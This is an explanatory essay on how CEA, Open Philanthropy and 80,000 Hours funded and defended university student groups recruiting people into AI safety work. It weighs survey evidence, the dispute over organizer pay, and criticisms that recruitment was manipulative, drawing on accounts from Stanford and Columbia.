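# How CEA, Open Philanthropy and student organizers defended university outreach on AI risk

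## What the student groups were and who paid for them, to mid-2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and then do it. They work on problems such as global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports EA groups around the world and runs the movement's conferences. Much of the money for this work came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives career advice and ranks world problems by how much good a person can do by working on them.

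That ranking helps explain why AI mattered so much in groups that were not officially about AI. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, co-founder Benjamin Todd explains that 80,000 Hours looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve most there. The organization began with global health. By 2016 it was arguing that AI could be catastrophic, and in August 2022 it released its longest problem profile on the subject, Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* restates the core argument that advanced AI might seek power and permanently disempower humanity. AI might also strengthen totalitarian regimes or help people build dangerous technologies, and very few people were working to prevent any of this. Many in the movement were also longtermists, who consider improving the long-run future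 a key moral priority, and for them a risk of extinction outweighed almost everything else.

### A student's path through a group

The stronger groups would tell new students about EA in the first weeks of term. Jessica McCurdy, who built CEA's program for new groups, suggested in July 2022 that organizers might spend over 90% of their organizing time on recruiting and other on-the-ground work for about two weeks, then go back to spending much more of it on learning.

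Stanford University's group is the best example to trace because Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who began running it in mid-2019, described his work in detail. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), he told other organizers to "advertise aggressively" through posters, class pages on social media, personal invitations and every mailing list they could post to. He found that students responded much better to talk of careers than to talk of donations, and that mentions of career planning and mentorship seemed to bring in the most sign-ups. In 2020 the group also gave an online introductory talk to incoming first-year students, which the organizers used to advertise their courses. About 50 people came to each of the first two rounds, according to his earlier post, *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too*.

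The main course was the introductory fellowship, a discussion course rather than a paid position. The entry *Introductory fellowship* on the movement's online forum describes the usual format as weekly readings and discussions over 6 to 10 weeks, in groups of 3 to 10. Stanford's first attempt put 15 to 20 people in one large weekly discussion with catered food. Only one became more involved afterwards, and Jeyapragasan put that down largely to a friendship with an organizer. He then switched to small groups, with two to five students for each organizer. After that, 5 to 10 Stanford participants regularly asked to do more at the end of a round, and one to three a quarter became highly engaged organizers. The group was also growing in other ways at the time, so the smaller format may not explain all of the improvement.

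Students who finished the course and seemed keen got a follow-up email and several one-to-one conversations about what to do next. They could take a more advanced fellowship, join the organizing team, or sign up for a scheme that matched newcomers with experienced members. There were also reading groups, including one that introduced AI safety and one on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk.

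The next step was often a trip to a retreat or conference. In April 2022, four groups in the American Midwest held a weekend retreat for promising members who had recently finished a fellowship. Conferences brought students together with people who already worked on these problems. CEA's December 2021 plan for top campuses mentioned a multi-day conference with free tickets and travel.

The next step was career planning. McCurdy recommended sessions in which a group's most committed members applied for advising from 80,000 Hours. Stanford had a career-planning "intensive". Its organizers also helped found the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which had faculty directors and support from Open Philanthropy. In 2021 SERI ran a 70-person summer research internship on existential risks and longtermism. Jeyapragasan advised setting up one-to-one talks with interested students who were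 about to graduate and encouraging them to apply for jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board.

These groups differed from other student clubs in what they were trying to produce. Jeyapragasan's working measure of success was the number of highly engaged members whose career plans were based on doing the most good possible, and he organized the group around it. Members had a default time and place for lunch every day, and some lived together. The group was setting up a database to check in every quarter with people who had drifted away. He spent about 40 hours a week on EA while finishing a master's degree, and a grant paid for his time, though he thought 10 to 20 hours would have covered the essentials.

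The Stanford group nearly disappeared in 2016, when its members graduated, and for a few years it had one active member. Jeyapragasan helped organize the revived group. By his own count, it took about ten people from knowing little about EA to being "super dedicated" to EA-guided careers, and encouraged at least five more who were already committed. He acknowledged that he was helped by being in the San Francisco Bay Area, by the grant, and by luck in his fellow organizers.

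Few groups were like Stanford's. CEA's *Growth and engagement in EA groups* (2023) reports a December 2022 census of EA groups of every kind. It counted people as "engaged" if they had spent at least 100 hours on EA material and taken some significant action. The median group reported six engaged people. The 13 groups with the most engaged people each had the equivalent of at least one full-time paid organizer, although CEA noted that the causation could run either way, since strong groups may also attract funding.

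### CEA's two tracks

CEA had been paying some organizers through its Community Building Grants. In May 2021 it decided to prioritize a short list of "focus universities" over other universities. By November there were 17, including Harvard, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Yale, MIT and Hong Kong University. According to CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%* (2021), the main criterion was the expected influence of an average graduate, with some weight on a group's record and the quality of its leaders. Thirteen of the 17 had at least one funded organizer that school year, up from six the year before. Most of the new posts were part-time. In mid-November Cambridge had the equivalent of 3.5 full-time organizers, while Princeton, Caltech and Hong Kong had none.

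In the same update, CEA estimated that about 970 people had started an eight-week EA fellowship, online or in person, in the third quarter of 2021, compared with 184 a year earlier. Participation probably did grow, but the size of the increase is uncertain. CEA was tracking more fellowships than before, and it had participant numbers for only half of the in-person introductory courses, so it used the median for the rest.

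In December 2021 CEA launched the Campus Specialist program, which offered at least two years of employment to people who would build a "Campus Centre" at a focus university. Each centre was to have an office, full-time staff and dozens of engaged students. CEA wanted at least a dozen centres by 2024, and hoped each would help eight or more people a year begin careers on the world's most important problems. Students could join as paid part-time interns.

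Other universities had the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), which aimed to help a couple of interested students build a functioning group within a semester. New organizers got regular calls with a mentor, a sample semester schedule, coaching on stalls and posters, help running a first introductory fellowship, a stipend and money for expenses. CEA (2022) reported that seven groups, including Berkeley, Cornell and Brigham Young University–Idaho, joined the fall 2021 pilot and brought a total of 105 students through a fellowship. Thirty groups joined the spring 2022 round.

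In April 2022 CEA reported that it had supported 32 new groups over the previous six months and received a user rating of 9.1 out of 10. The rating matches the pilot's score for how likely participants were to recommend the program, so it appears to come from seven groups rather than all 32. It measures organizers' satisfaction, not what happened to their groups' members. There is clearer evidence of demand, since 97 universities applied in the summer round that closed in July 2022. CEA took 81 groups into a two-week starter program, and 56 of them went on to UGAP.

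### The handover to Open Philanthropy

The Campus Specialist program lasted about four months. On 13 April 2022 CEA announced that it was ending its paid programs at focus universities and would refer organizers who wanted funding to Open Philanthropy. UGAP and grants to city and national groups would continue.

The head of CEA's groups team gave lack of focus as the main reason for the move. In one year the team had tried to serve new university groups, established ones, and city and national groups, all with different needs. Requests for basic support at the focus universities had more than tripled, which left little time to experiment. Established organizers had asked for more management and more stable careers, but weekly remote calls with a manager were less useful to them than CEA had hoped. CEA also worried that seeming to "own" the field was discouraging others from trying things,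 and saw some evidence that this had already happened. It described the move as tactical and said it was just as excited about work at these universities as before.

The evidence included a January 2022 survey in which CEA asked some full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate, from 1 to 7, the usefulness of 13 kinds of support from CEA and eight kinds from other people and organizations. CEA's support averaged 4.2 and the other support averaged 5.1. CEA also surveyed organizers of less developed groups at focus universities after a summit that month. They gave both types of support higher average ratings, but CEA's was again lower, at 4.8 compared with 5.4.

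CEA attached several cautions to the first survey. It had divided its own support into finer categories, which may have lowered the score for each one. Some of the listed retreats were for organizers less involved than the respondents. A low average might also be acceptable if a service was very useful to a few people and easy for everyone else to ignore. The sample also seems to have been tiny. CEA published total scores of 246 for its own activities and 201 for the others, and dividing these by the averages gives about 59 and 39 individual ratings, or roughly five answers per item. CEA used the survey to decide who should serve a handful of demanding customers, and the sample was large enough for that, but the survey didn't measure whether the groups helped students.

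Open Philanthropy offered two replacements. The University Organizer Fellowship paid people, students or not, to run or support student groups part-time or full-time at any university in the world. Open Philanthropy also covered group expenses, commonly between $2,000 and $40,000 a year. Unlike CEA, it did not fund only EA groups. Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who explained the programs in August 2022, also wanted to fund groups on AI safety, existential risk, rationality and forecasting. The money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget. They provided no mentoring or retreats and referred groups to UGAP and others for that. By that month they had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated directly.

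The Century Fellowship supported far fewer people, giving each two years of funding, starting at $100,000 a year, to work on problems that could affect the long-term future. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship* page listed leading a student group as one of several suggested uses. Fellows who supported student groups also got $100,000 a year for group expenses. The 2022 cohort had eight members and cost $1,889,027 over the two years, not counting outside funding, according to Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort*. Its members included Jeyapragasan, two people who had run the EA groups at Oxford and Columbia and were now building the field of AI safety, and a mathematics student who had taken leave from Columbia to do AI safety research.

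The larger sum went to the University Organizer Fellowship. Open Philanthropy listed about $5,873,322 in grants to members of that program for 2022 to 2024, on a page last updated in April 2024. The page names more than a hundred places, from Harvard and Oxford to Hanoi University of Science and Technology and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. The figure covers more than AI outreach. Some of the money went to AI safety groups, such as the one at Groningen, but much of the list consists of general EA groups, where a student might end up working on malaria or farm animals, and Bergal and Zabel were willing to fund EA groups focused mainly on present-day problems. Open Philanthropy published no breakdown by cause. The figure also leaves out some of what organizers received, since CEA paid the UGAP stipends and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate grantmaker, supported some organizers.

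## The case for recruiting and paying students

Open Philanthropy paid student organizers because it thought it had more money for protecting the long-term future than good people to spend it on. Bergal and Zabel made that case in August 2022, and added that the money might have to go out quickly if dangerous AI was close. Their reasoning, together with what 80,000 Hours was telling students, comes down to five steps:

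1. Advanced AI poses an urgent and very serious risk.
2. Donors have plenty of money for reducing that risk, but suitable people are scarce.
3. Students can still change course cheaply.
4. Student groups cause some of them to do so.
5. Student groups are therefore worth funding.

The middle three steps are empirical claims. The first is partly empirical, since it depends on what AI systems will be able to do and when, but it also depends on how much weight a person gives future generations. The conclusion also requires that recruits do more good than harm, that they are ready in time, and that the money achieves more in student groups than elsewhere, none of which is on the list.

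The claim that students can change course without giving up much is the easiest to accept. As a student at Cambridge, Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year persuaded him to gather information about AI safety instead of waiting until he was sure. He nearly took a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, but then spent a year on AI safety internships. Someone with a mortgage and ten years in banking would have had to give up much more to do the same. Nanda's story appears in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), and Bergal admits that she partly cherry-picked her examples.

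### How 80,000 Hours ranks AI, and what it tells students

Ranking problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability requires judgment. In a reply to OmariZi's *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, an old EA Forum thread, 80,000 Hours explained why it ranked AI above factory farming. It rated the two problems similarly for neglectedness and solvability, but judged the scale of AI alignment to be 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because AI could contribute to human extinction or have other very long-term effects. It also described the ranking as partly an overall judgment call. A student who cares less about the distant future could accept all the facts in that comparison and still put factory farming first.

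80,000 Hours now ranks the risks of advanced AI highest in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its career guide. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that for many other risks the number is in the tens. 80,000 Hours calls the full list a "best guess" in its introduction, which Small Wars Journal reprinted in January as *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026).

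In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours went further, announcing in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that its proactive work would go toward helping people make the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) go safely. Its existing material on other problems stayed online. In the EA Forum version, 80,000 Hours said it was making the change because AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030 and few people were working on the risks. A few months later, it removed "building effective altruism" from its main list of problems, along with global priorities research and improving institutional decision making. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) says the change was for clarity and simplicity, and that 80,000 Hours still values such work.

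80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, gives students fairly conventional practical advice. It suggests that would-be researchers take machine learning classes, read safety papers and apply for research fellowships. People drawn to policy might study economics or political science, volunteer on a campaign and apply for policy fellowships. The review also urges readers to consider fieldbuilding, its term for recruiting and training people and running programs that support them, and points students to a fellowship for starting campus AI safety groups. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's EA group before joining 80,000 Hours, gives the broadest version of the advice: "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding."

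The review also warns that fieldbuilding has no clear career ladder, typically pays less than technical work and counts for less with employers outside AI safety. It says recruiters can also steer people away from something better, bring in people who do harm, or put off the most capable students, who have other good options. 80,000 Hours thinks such outcomes are much rarer than good ones and that few people give up after one bad impression. But it concedes that people who never got involved are hard to survey, so the second belief is mostly a guess.

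Some critics say that students adopt the ranking without really weighing any of this up. Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia's EA group, suspected this of his own members. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), he wrote that people might be content to leave the choice of cause to 80,000 Hours, but that few "would have the guts to openly admit" it. A commenter replied by asking whether people also need a background in climate science before deciding that climate change matters most. That answer is reasonable up to a point, since nobody can research every problem, and an undergraduate who trusts a careful organization may do better than one who works alone.

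Deference does more damage when people take the resulting agreement as evidence. If 30 members of a group prioritize AI because they trust the same list, their agreement gives a newcomer no more reason to prioritize it than the list did. The list isn't wholly independent of the movement either. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes the organization as saying that it sends major research to outside reviewers and regularly surveys domain experts and "generalist advisors who share our values". Advisers who share the organization's values can catch factual mistakes, but they are less likely to challenge the values that put AI so far ahead.

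Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours answered worries about the 2025 shift by saying that an explicit focus on AGI could make the organization's views more transparent, and that its career guide and planning template should be useful whatever cause a reader prefers. The transparency does help, because a student can more easily discount advice from an organization that openly specializes in AI than from one that looks like a neutral career service.

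### Who the field is short of

In 2022, people who described a talent bottleneck mostly meant that too few people worked on AI risk. Since then, many more have tried to join. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career AI safety researchers with mentors, rose roughly 20-fold over three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in late 2025. The program's admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's.

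Employers still report shortages. 80,000 Hours says some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and they tend to get several offers. Senior posts are especially hard to fill. The field has many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers, so experienced researchers sometimes have to manage others whether or not they are good at it.

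The supply of people is also skewed toward research. Kairos and Constellation, which run training programs, estimated that about 2,000 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with around 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of a three-month fellowship. At the same time, it heard from only a few qualified people for a job helping to run the fellowship.

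"Talent bottleneck" is still a fair description, but the shortage is now mainly of experienced researchers, managers, mentors and people who can run things. Students who want to do research are joining the field's most oversupplied group. Student groups can help with the shortage if their members grow into senior staff, or if running a group teaches organizers to manage. MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students, and Ryan Kidd, who has co-led it since late 2022, had helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland. McCurdy's *Rekindling the Fire*, a set of slides for a talk on community building, quotes Claire Zabel as saying that good student organizers often have management and recruiting experience that is rare at their age. This is a better argument for paying a few very good organizers than for enlarging the introductory courses.

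Much of this evidence comes from organizations with a stake in the answer. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours and MATS, and is Transformer's main funder. 80,000 Hours also thanks Bergal for commenting on its career review. I trust the reports of unfilled management jobs more than the general claim that fieldbuilding is neglected, because employers have little to gain by inventing vacancies.

### What the surveys measured

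Zabel cited a survey as evidence that EA groups change people's careers. Respondents, who worked on the projects Open Philanthropy valued most, gave EA groups 6 to 7% of the credit they assigned to all EA and EA-adjacent sources for their current path. Student groups received two thirds to three quarters of that share, or about 4 to 5% of the total.

The split between student and other groups matches the results of a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020 and later published in part. Eli Rose and Zabel invited people whom they or their advisers expected to do unusually valuable work, and 217 answered. Most of the effects they reported probably happened between 2015 and 2018. Respondents rated 34 organizations, authors and meeting places. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with matching negative scores for harm. No item got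 more than 10% of the points, so groups, with 6 or 7%, were among the stronger influences.

However, the result depended on the question. EA groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents named their biggest influences without a list, but fourth or seventh when they chose from the list. Only about 45 to 50% of the influences they named unprompted had a clear connection to EA. The rest included a supportive family and a naturally altruistic character, so student groups' share of everything that shaped these careers would be smaller than 4 to 5%.

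The credit was also concentrated at a few universities. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all the points for groups, or 53% when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to the people whose careers it valued most. Some other groups were too new to have had much effect, but the survey still gives far better support for funding a strong group at Stanford than for funding groups in the hundred or so places that later received grants.

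A second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents. Bergal reports that 25% of them listed a university group among their four most important influences, ahead of 80,000 Hours at 20% and EA conferences at 12%. The 25% is a share of people, while the 6 to 7% from 2020 was a share of credit, so the two figures don't show how much the groups' influence changed. Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through the organizations it was assessing, and that people may have thought of programs her team funded because it was asking the questions. The answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022.

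Neither survey can show counterfactual impact. Suppose five members of a group go into AI safety, and four of them would have found it within a year through a blog or a friend. All five may sincerely credit the group, although it added only one career and sped up four. The 2020 survey asked people to consider what would have happened otherwise, but they could only guess. Rose acknowledged having "primarily data about success stories", with very little about people who started on this path and left, and almost nothing about people whom a group had put off. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited, and some may already have been committed.

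Outreach has a much larger effect if it adds a career than if it speeds one up. Bergal's main argument is that a person who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI risk nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. But Catherine Brewer, one of her examples, guessed that having people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety led her to take it seriously about six months sooner. Six months is just over 1% of a 40-year career, far short of a doubling, though the earlier start led Brewer to a summer fellowship she found useful and could matter a great deal if the critical years are close. Comparing similar applicants whom a program narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected would give a much better estimate than either survey.

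### Whether recruits arrive in time, and on the right side

A first-year student who joins a group in late 2026 will usually graduate around 2030, and 80,000 Hours thought AGI was plausible by that year. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. The commenter would therefore put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

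Another comment on the same essay predicted that mentors would gain little from working with newcomers who couldn't contribute to research, so those newcomers would get fewer chances to advance. Managing a team of AI agents might not help them either, because an AI agent could soon do that job as well as someone with little background in AI safety.

Defenders of recruitment replied that some university students do useful work less than a year after getting involved. Adam Kaufman, for example, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat for Harvard's AI safety group, and later took time off from his degree to work there. Defenders also argued that much of the value lies outside research, in policy and in helping people understand the risks. These arguments support finding a few students who are nearly ready, or who would suit policy and communications work. They give much weaker support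 to a broad program that expects most of its members to become junior researchers in four years.

Recruits might also make the danger worse by joining the companies that build advanced AI. One commenter argued that capacity-building may have been strongly harmful so far if it gets the blame for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Others replied that it should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks. A commenter from MATS estimated that about eight of its alumni work in safety jobs for every one whose work makes AI more capable. That is reassuring about MATS, but members of student groups may turn out differently, because MATS mentors choose from a large pool of people who already want to do safety research.

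### The dispute over pay

For full-time work, Open Philanthropy offered US undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year and other US organizers $60,000 to $95,000. In the UK, it offered undergraduates £31,800 to £47,800 and other organizers £35,800 to £55,900. Part-time organizers received a proportion of these amounts. At 2,000 hours a year, the US undergraduate range works out to $22.50 to $40 an hour.

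Zabel defended generous pay for organizers. Leaving aside the other risks of paying people, she was fairly confident that raising an organizer's rate from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. She wrote that an average group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

She didn't say how many hours she had in mind. If a group has one paid organizer who works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, or 450 hours a year, the raise costs 450 × $15 = $6,750. A funder who gave it to 20 such groups would spend $135,000 and could expect one extra very strong group for that year. If the raise improved the odds by only 1 point, the funder would need to give it to 100 groups, at a cost of $675,000. Three paid organizers per group would triple either total.

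Whether $135,000 is a good price depends on what the extra group produces. If it sent two more people a year into valuable work than an average group would, the cost would be $67,500 each. If only one in three of those people needed the group to enter that work, the cost would be about $200,000 for each one who did. Open Philanthropy was willing to spend more than that on each Century Fellow, so Zabel's conclusion is plausible at 5 points. At 1 point, the cost would be about $1 million per person. She gave no evidence for the 5 points, and kept Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness estimates private because they were rough and contained sensitive judgments. She called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years.

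The critics in effect disputed those 5 points. Banerjee said that Open Philanthropy's program had paid him "an outrageous amount of money", but that the pay hadn't made him take the role more seriously. He doubted that it led other organizers to work much longer, since most of those he knew came from wealthy families. He proposed paying according to need or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour, and dropping pay altogether if the program's exit survey found little benefit.

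Others thought high pay could make groups worse. A former Columbia student commenting on Banerjee's essay pointed out that the further pay rises above the going rate for a campus job, the more it attracts people who mainly want the money. Unlike a company, a student club has little ability to assess people or dismiss them. Another commenter feared that organizers who expect better funding for promoting AI safety would gradually come to believe in it, because that is more comfortable than promoting something they doubt. A third said he was sure he could have got CEA funding by falsely claiming to prioritize AI. He never tried, so his remark is better evidence of what students thought funders wanted than of how funders chose.

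Zabel had raised the first of these worries herself. She accepted that generous funding could attract people who didn't share Open Philanthropy's goals, that organizers' results were hard to measure and that her team had limited time for vetting. But she had also heard many anecdotes of low pay putting off promising people, some of whom chose paths she considered less valuable. Another commenter added that these jobs weren't advertised like ordinary vacancies, and that organizers had to apply individually and pass an interview. Such screening should stop most people who are only after the money. It does less to keep pay from gradually influencing the beliefs of sincere organizers, because they have nothing to hide in an interview.

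Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, replied to Banerjee from her own experience. She had worked several part-time jobs in college, and being paid to run her group let her spend that time on it instead. In her last semester she no longer needed the money and turned it down. She thought stipends could give some organizers, though not all, much more time for their groups. She was sympathetic to paying by need but said that need was hard to track, so CEA required organizers to request its own, separate stipends. It also held back part of the money until the end of the semester, when it could check that they had met its requirements. CEA was already considering whether to stop offering stipends, and it later stopped offering them to undergraduates.

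McCurdy and Banerjee could both be right, since a stipend frees up time only for students who would otherwise need to earn the money elsewhere. That makes CEA's opt-in stipend easier to defend than a high rate for everyone. But Zabel supported the higher rate in the hope of attracting and keeping better organizers, and neither McCurdy's nor Banerjee's account shows whether it would.

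## Honesty rules for organizers and the criticism they met, 2022 to 2023

Besides complaining about pay, the critics said that student groups led newcomers to conclusions about AI that the newcomers hadn't really reached for themselves. Some called this manipulative. That word needs a definition, because every campus group tries to influence people, and there is nothing wrong with changing a student's mind by giving good reasons.

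*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper about AI systems, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation in a way that also applies to people. Rational persuaders are open about their goal and leave the other person room to reflect, while manipulators deliberately get around the other person's ability to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics including guilt trips, peer pressure, threats to withdraw a friendship and playing on someone's fears. A speaker who says only true things can still manipulate by holding back facts the listener would want to know.

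For a student group, this comes down to four questions:

- Do organizers tell students what they hope the students will end up doing?
- Can students disagree or leave without losing friends, status or opportunities?
- Do students hear the best arguments against a view as well as the arguments for it?
- Do students have time to think it over, and people outside the group to talk to?

An answer of "no" is a problem even if nobody meant harm. But manipulation, strictly speaking, is deliberate, so an excited 19-year-old who runs a one-sided discussion has usually done something less serious.

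### Hawking's warning

In May 2022, Theo Hawking argued in *Bad omens in current community building* that groups trying to produce as many committed members as possible were driving away careful thinkers. Most of the evidence was personal. One of Hawking's friends took an introductory fellowship, where the organizers invited him to criticize the opening arguments. When he did, they thanked him but gave no satisfying answer, then kept building on the same claims.

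Hawking also objected to organizers who read introductory talks from a script, or who recorded one-to-one conversations in a contact database without asking. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. A script is fairly harmless, since national organizations often give their local chapters a standard talk. Recording conversations secretly is worse, because students may think they are having a friendly chat while the organizer is tracking them as prospects.

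Hawking imagined two students to explain how this could damage a group. Alice has heard many clever people argue for strange ideas. She disputes the assumptions in the first session, gets no real answer and leaves unimpressed. Bob is looking for direction, finds the arguments persuasive and partly wants them to be true. An organizer who measures success by the number of highly engaged members will spend more time with Bob. Bob may then become an organizer and recruit more people like himself. The group won't learn what it lost, because Alice has no reason to come back and explain.

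Hawking thought this could make the talent bottleneck worse. In a survey about the skills they most lacked, movement leaders had ranked policy expertise, management and good judgment about priorities above technical AI expertise. Hawking guessed that people with these skills were less likely to sign up quickly. A commenter pointed out that the survey was nearly three years old.

Hawking conceded that concentrating on a few committed people made more sense for AI safety than for most problems, because one person working on it might be worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who only thought it sounded important. But Hawking believed that the very best safety researchers had unusually good judgment, so a group that attracted more people by being less careful might lose the ones who mattered most. This is plausible, but Hawking offered no data for it and called part of the model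 speculative.

Nobody knew how many students the groups were putting off. At one Cambridge freshers' fair, people at a nearby table overheard about ten groups of three call EA a cult after visiting its stall. They were only about 1% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed by that day, but that figure leaves out anyone who thought the same and kept quiet.

James Aung, of the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, agreed with all of Hawking's practical advice but thought the problem was that organizers were overstretched. Most of the organizers he knew were students with a few hours a week for the group, and they talked to people who already agreed because it was easier. He hadn't seen funders press them hard for numbers, and he thought most groups were too chaotic to optimize for anything.

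Stanford's group was an exception because Jeyapragasan had deliberately organized it around the number of highly engaged members. But for the typical small group, Aung's explanation is at least as believable as Hawking's. Aung's explanation supports giving groups more resources, so that organizers have time for Alice. If Hawking was right, more resources could help organizers find more Bobs.

Aung also told organizers that it was "not your job to make someone an EA". As a student he had argued with people who disagreed, and he thought he had done it badly. He now recommended patience, because organizers in a hurry tend to persuade instead of explain.

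### CEA's advice, July 2022

On 29 July, McCurdy published *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers*, which set out what CEA was telling organizers as they started UGAP. She listed Hawking's post among those that had influenced the advice or prompted her to publish it. But much of the wording came from a Global Challenges Project presentation, so the post may not have changed the content much.

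McCurdy told organizers to admit when they didn't know something and offer to look for the answer with the student. She said they should spend more than about a fifth of their time learning, and should describe their own beliefs instead of reciting the movement's. She described their role as "to empower and enable talent, not to evangelize or persuade". She advised against guilt trips, though a guilt-inducing talk by the philosopher Peter Singer had brought her into EA. If someone stopped coming and didn't answer a few messages, she said, organizers should probably accept it. They should also check whether gender, ethnic or socioeconomic minorities were leaving more often than others, since that might mean something other than the ideas was putting people off.

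These rules address most of the test, but the main gap is in the first question. McCurdy asked for honesty and openness in general, but she didn't specifically ask organizers to tell newcomers that they hoped for career changes. CEA wasn't hiding this, since she published the advice on a public forum, but a first-year student who stopped at a stall for free snacks was unlikely to have read it.

In the same document, McCurdy told organizers to concentrate on highly engaged members after the first recruiting push. She reasoned that someone who chose a career through careful cause prioritization might do orders of magnitude more good than someone who only redirected some donations. She suggested having many one-to-one conversations with the keenest members and building real friendships through board games and trips to the beach.

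The two sets of advice are compatible in principle, because McCurdy wanted organizers to focus on people who would "reason deeply" about EA principles as well as act on them, and Alice does reason deeply. But organizers can see whether someone has applied for career advising or signed up for a conference much more easily than they can see how well that person thinks, so a busy student told to divide time "proportionately to impact" will probably choose Bob.

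McCurdy was right that people discuss their values and careers more easily with friends. But if a student's closest friends are all in the group, and organizers spend most of their time with the most committed members, a student who doubts the group's conclusions has a lot to lose, even if nobody makes threats. Hawking had warned against making respect and friendship depend on saying that AI safety was a big deal. McCurdy told organizers to let people go but didn't tell them to stay friends with those who left, which would have done more to make leaving easy.

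One commenter thought that organizers were already too humble. The commenter wrote that newcomers who ask about some other problem often want to know what people in EA think of it, and that there may be a clear answer. The commenter thought giving that answer was more honest than saying vaguely that EA respects many values. This is a good point, and the test supports it. Organizers who are convinced that AI is the most important problem should say so, give their reasons and then give the best objection, because pretending to have no view would hide their aim.

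Organizers also had to decide what to leave out. One who had run a university group for two years avoided mentioning animal welfare in first conversations because it put off more people than any other topic. The organizer wanted systematic evidence that the omission did harm before giving up the extra attendance. Nobody had such evidence, and a five-minute conversation can't cover everything. Still, the organizer's stated reason for leaving the topic out was that students would care about it, which is also the best reason to tell them soon afterwards.

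### Whom Open Philanthropy would fund

Open Philanthropy relied mainly on choosing the right people. In the August 2022 explanation by Bergal and Zabel, Bergal listed three main criteria for funding an organizer. The person should be truth-seeking and open-minded. They should understand the group's subject well, or at least know where their understanding was weak. They should also have enough social skill not to put people off badly, which she called a much lower bar than being outgoing. She considered ambition, friendliness and taking ideas seriously useful extras.

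Bergal was wary of ambitious organizers who didn't understand the material or cared less about the truth. They could be riskier than less energetic ones, because they might misrepresent important ideas to more people, put off promising students and damage the community's culture. A confused student with a big mailing list and a retreat budget can mislead a few hundred people, compared with a handful in a single reading group.

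She relaxed the criteria when a strong co-organizer vouched for the person, when the job was mostly logistics, or when the group was far from the movement's centers. For remote groups, she reasoned that few people there had heard the ideas, a better organizer was unlikely to come along soon, and a weak one would have less effect on the wider community. The exception for remote groups protects the movement's culture better than it protects the students, who have fewer chances to hear the same ideas from someone who understands them.

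Open Philanthropy made 47 offers from 78 direct evaluations, turning down about two in five organizers. Bergal and Zabel didn't break down the reasons, and the figure can't show whether the chosen organizers behaved well once they were running groups. Bergal acknowledged that the bar might be too low or too high. She wrote that if mediocre organizers did little lasting harm, Open Philanthropy should have been funding more people.

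### What happened at Columbia

The best-known account of what could go wrong was Dave Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (August 2023), in which he explained why he had resigned as president of Columbia's EA group and stepped away from the movement.

Banerjee first heard of the group as a freshman, from people who said it was a cult. A friend told him each week about the introductory fellowship, and in the spring he joined it himself. He loved it and felt he had found people who wanted to improve the world and had no interest in Columbia's "sellout culture". When he asked how to do more, the organizers told him about the EA Global conference in San Francisco and a retreat for longtermist community builders. He applied to both and got in, and three months after getting involved he was on his way to California.

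He enjoyed the conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations. At the retreat he felt lost. People kept bringing up ideas he knew nothing about, and he would nod and say they made sense. He knew he shouldn't change his beliefs too much after any one conversation. But almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritized it.

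He needed several months, and a rereading of critics including Hawking, to decide that he had fooled himself. In the meantime, people had rewarded him socially for his new views. When he later said he might not be a longtermist, he had to explain why, although nobody had asked him to justify agreeing.

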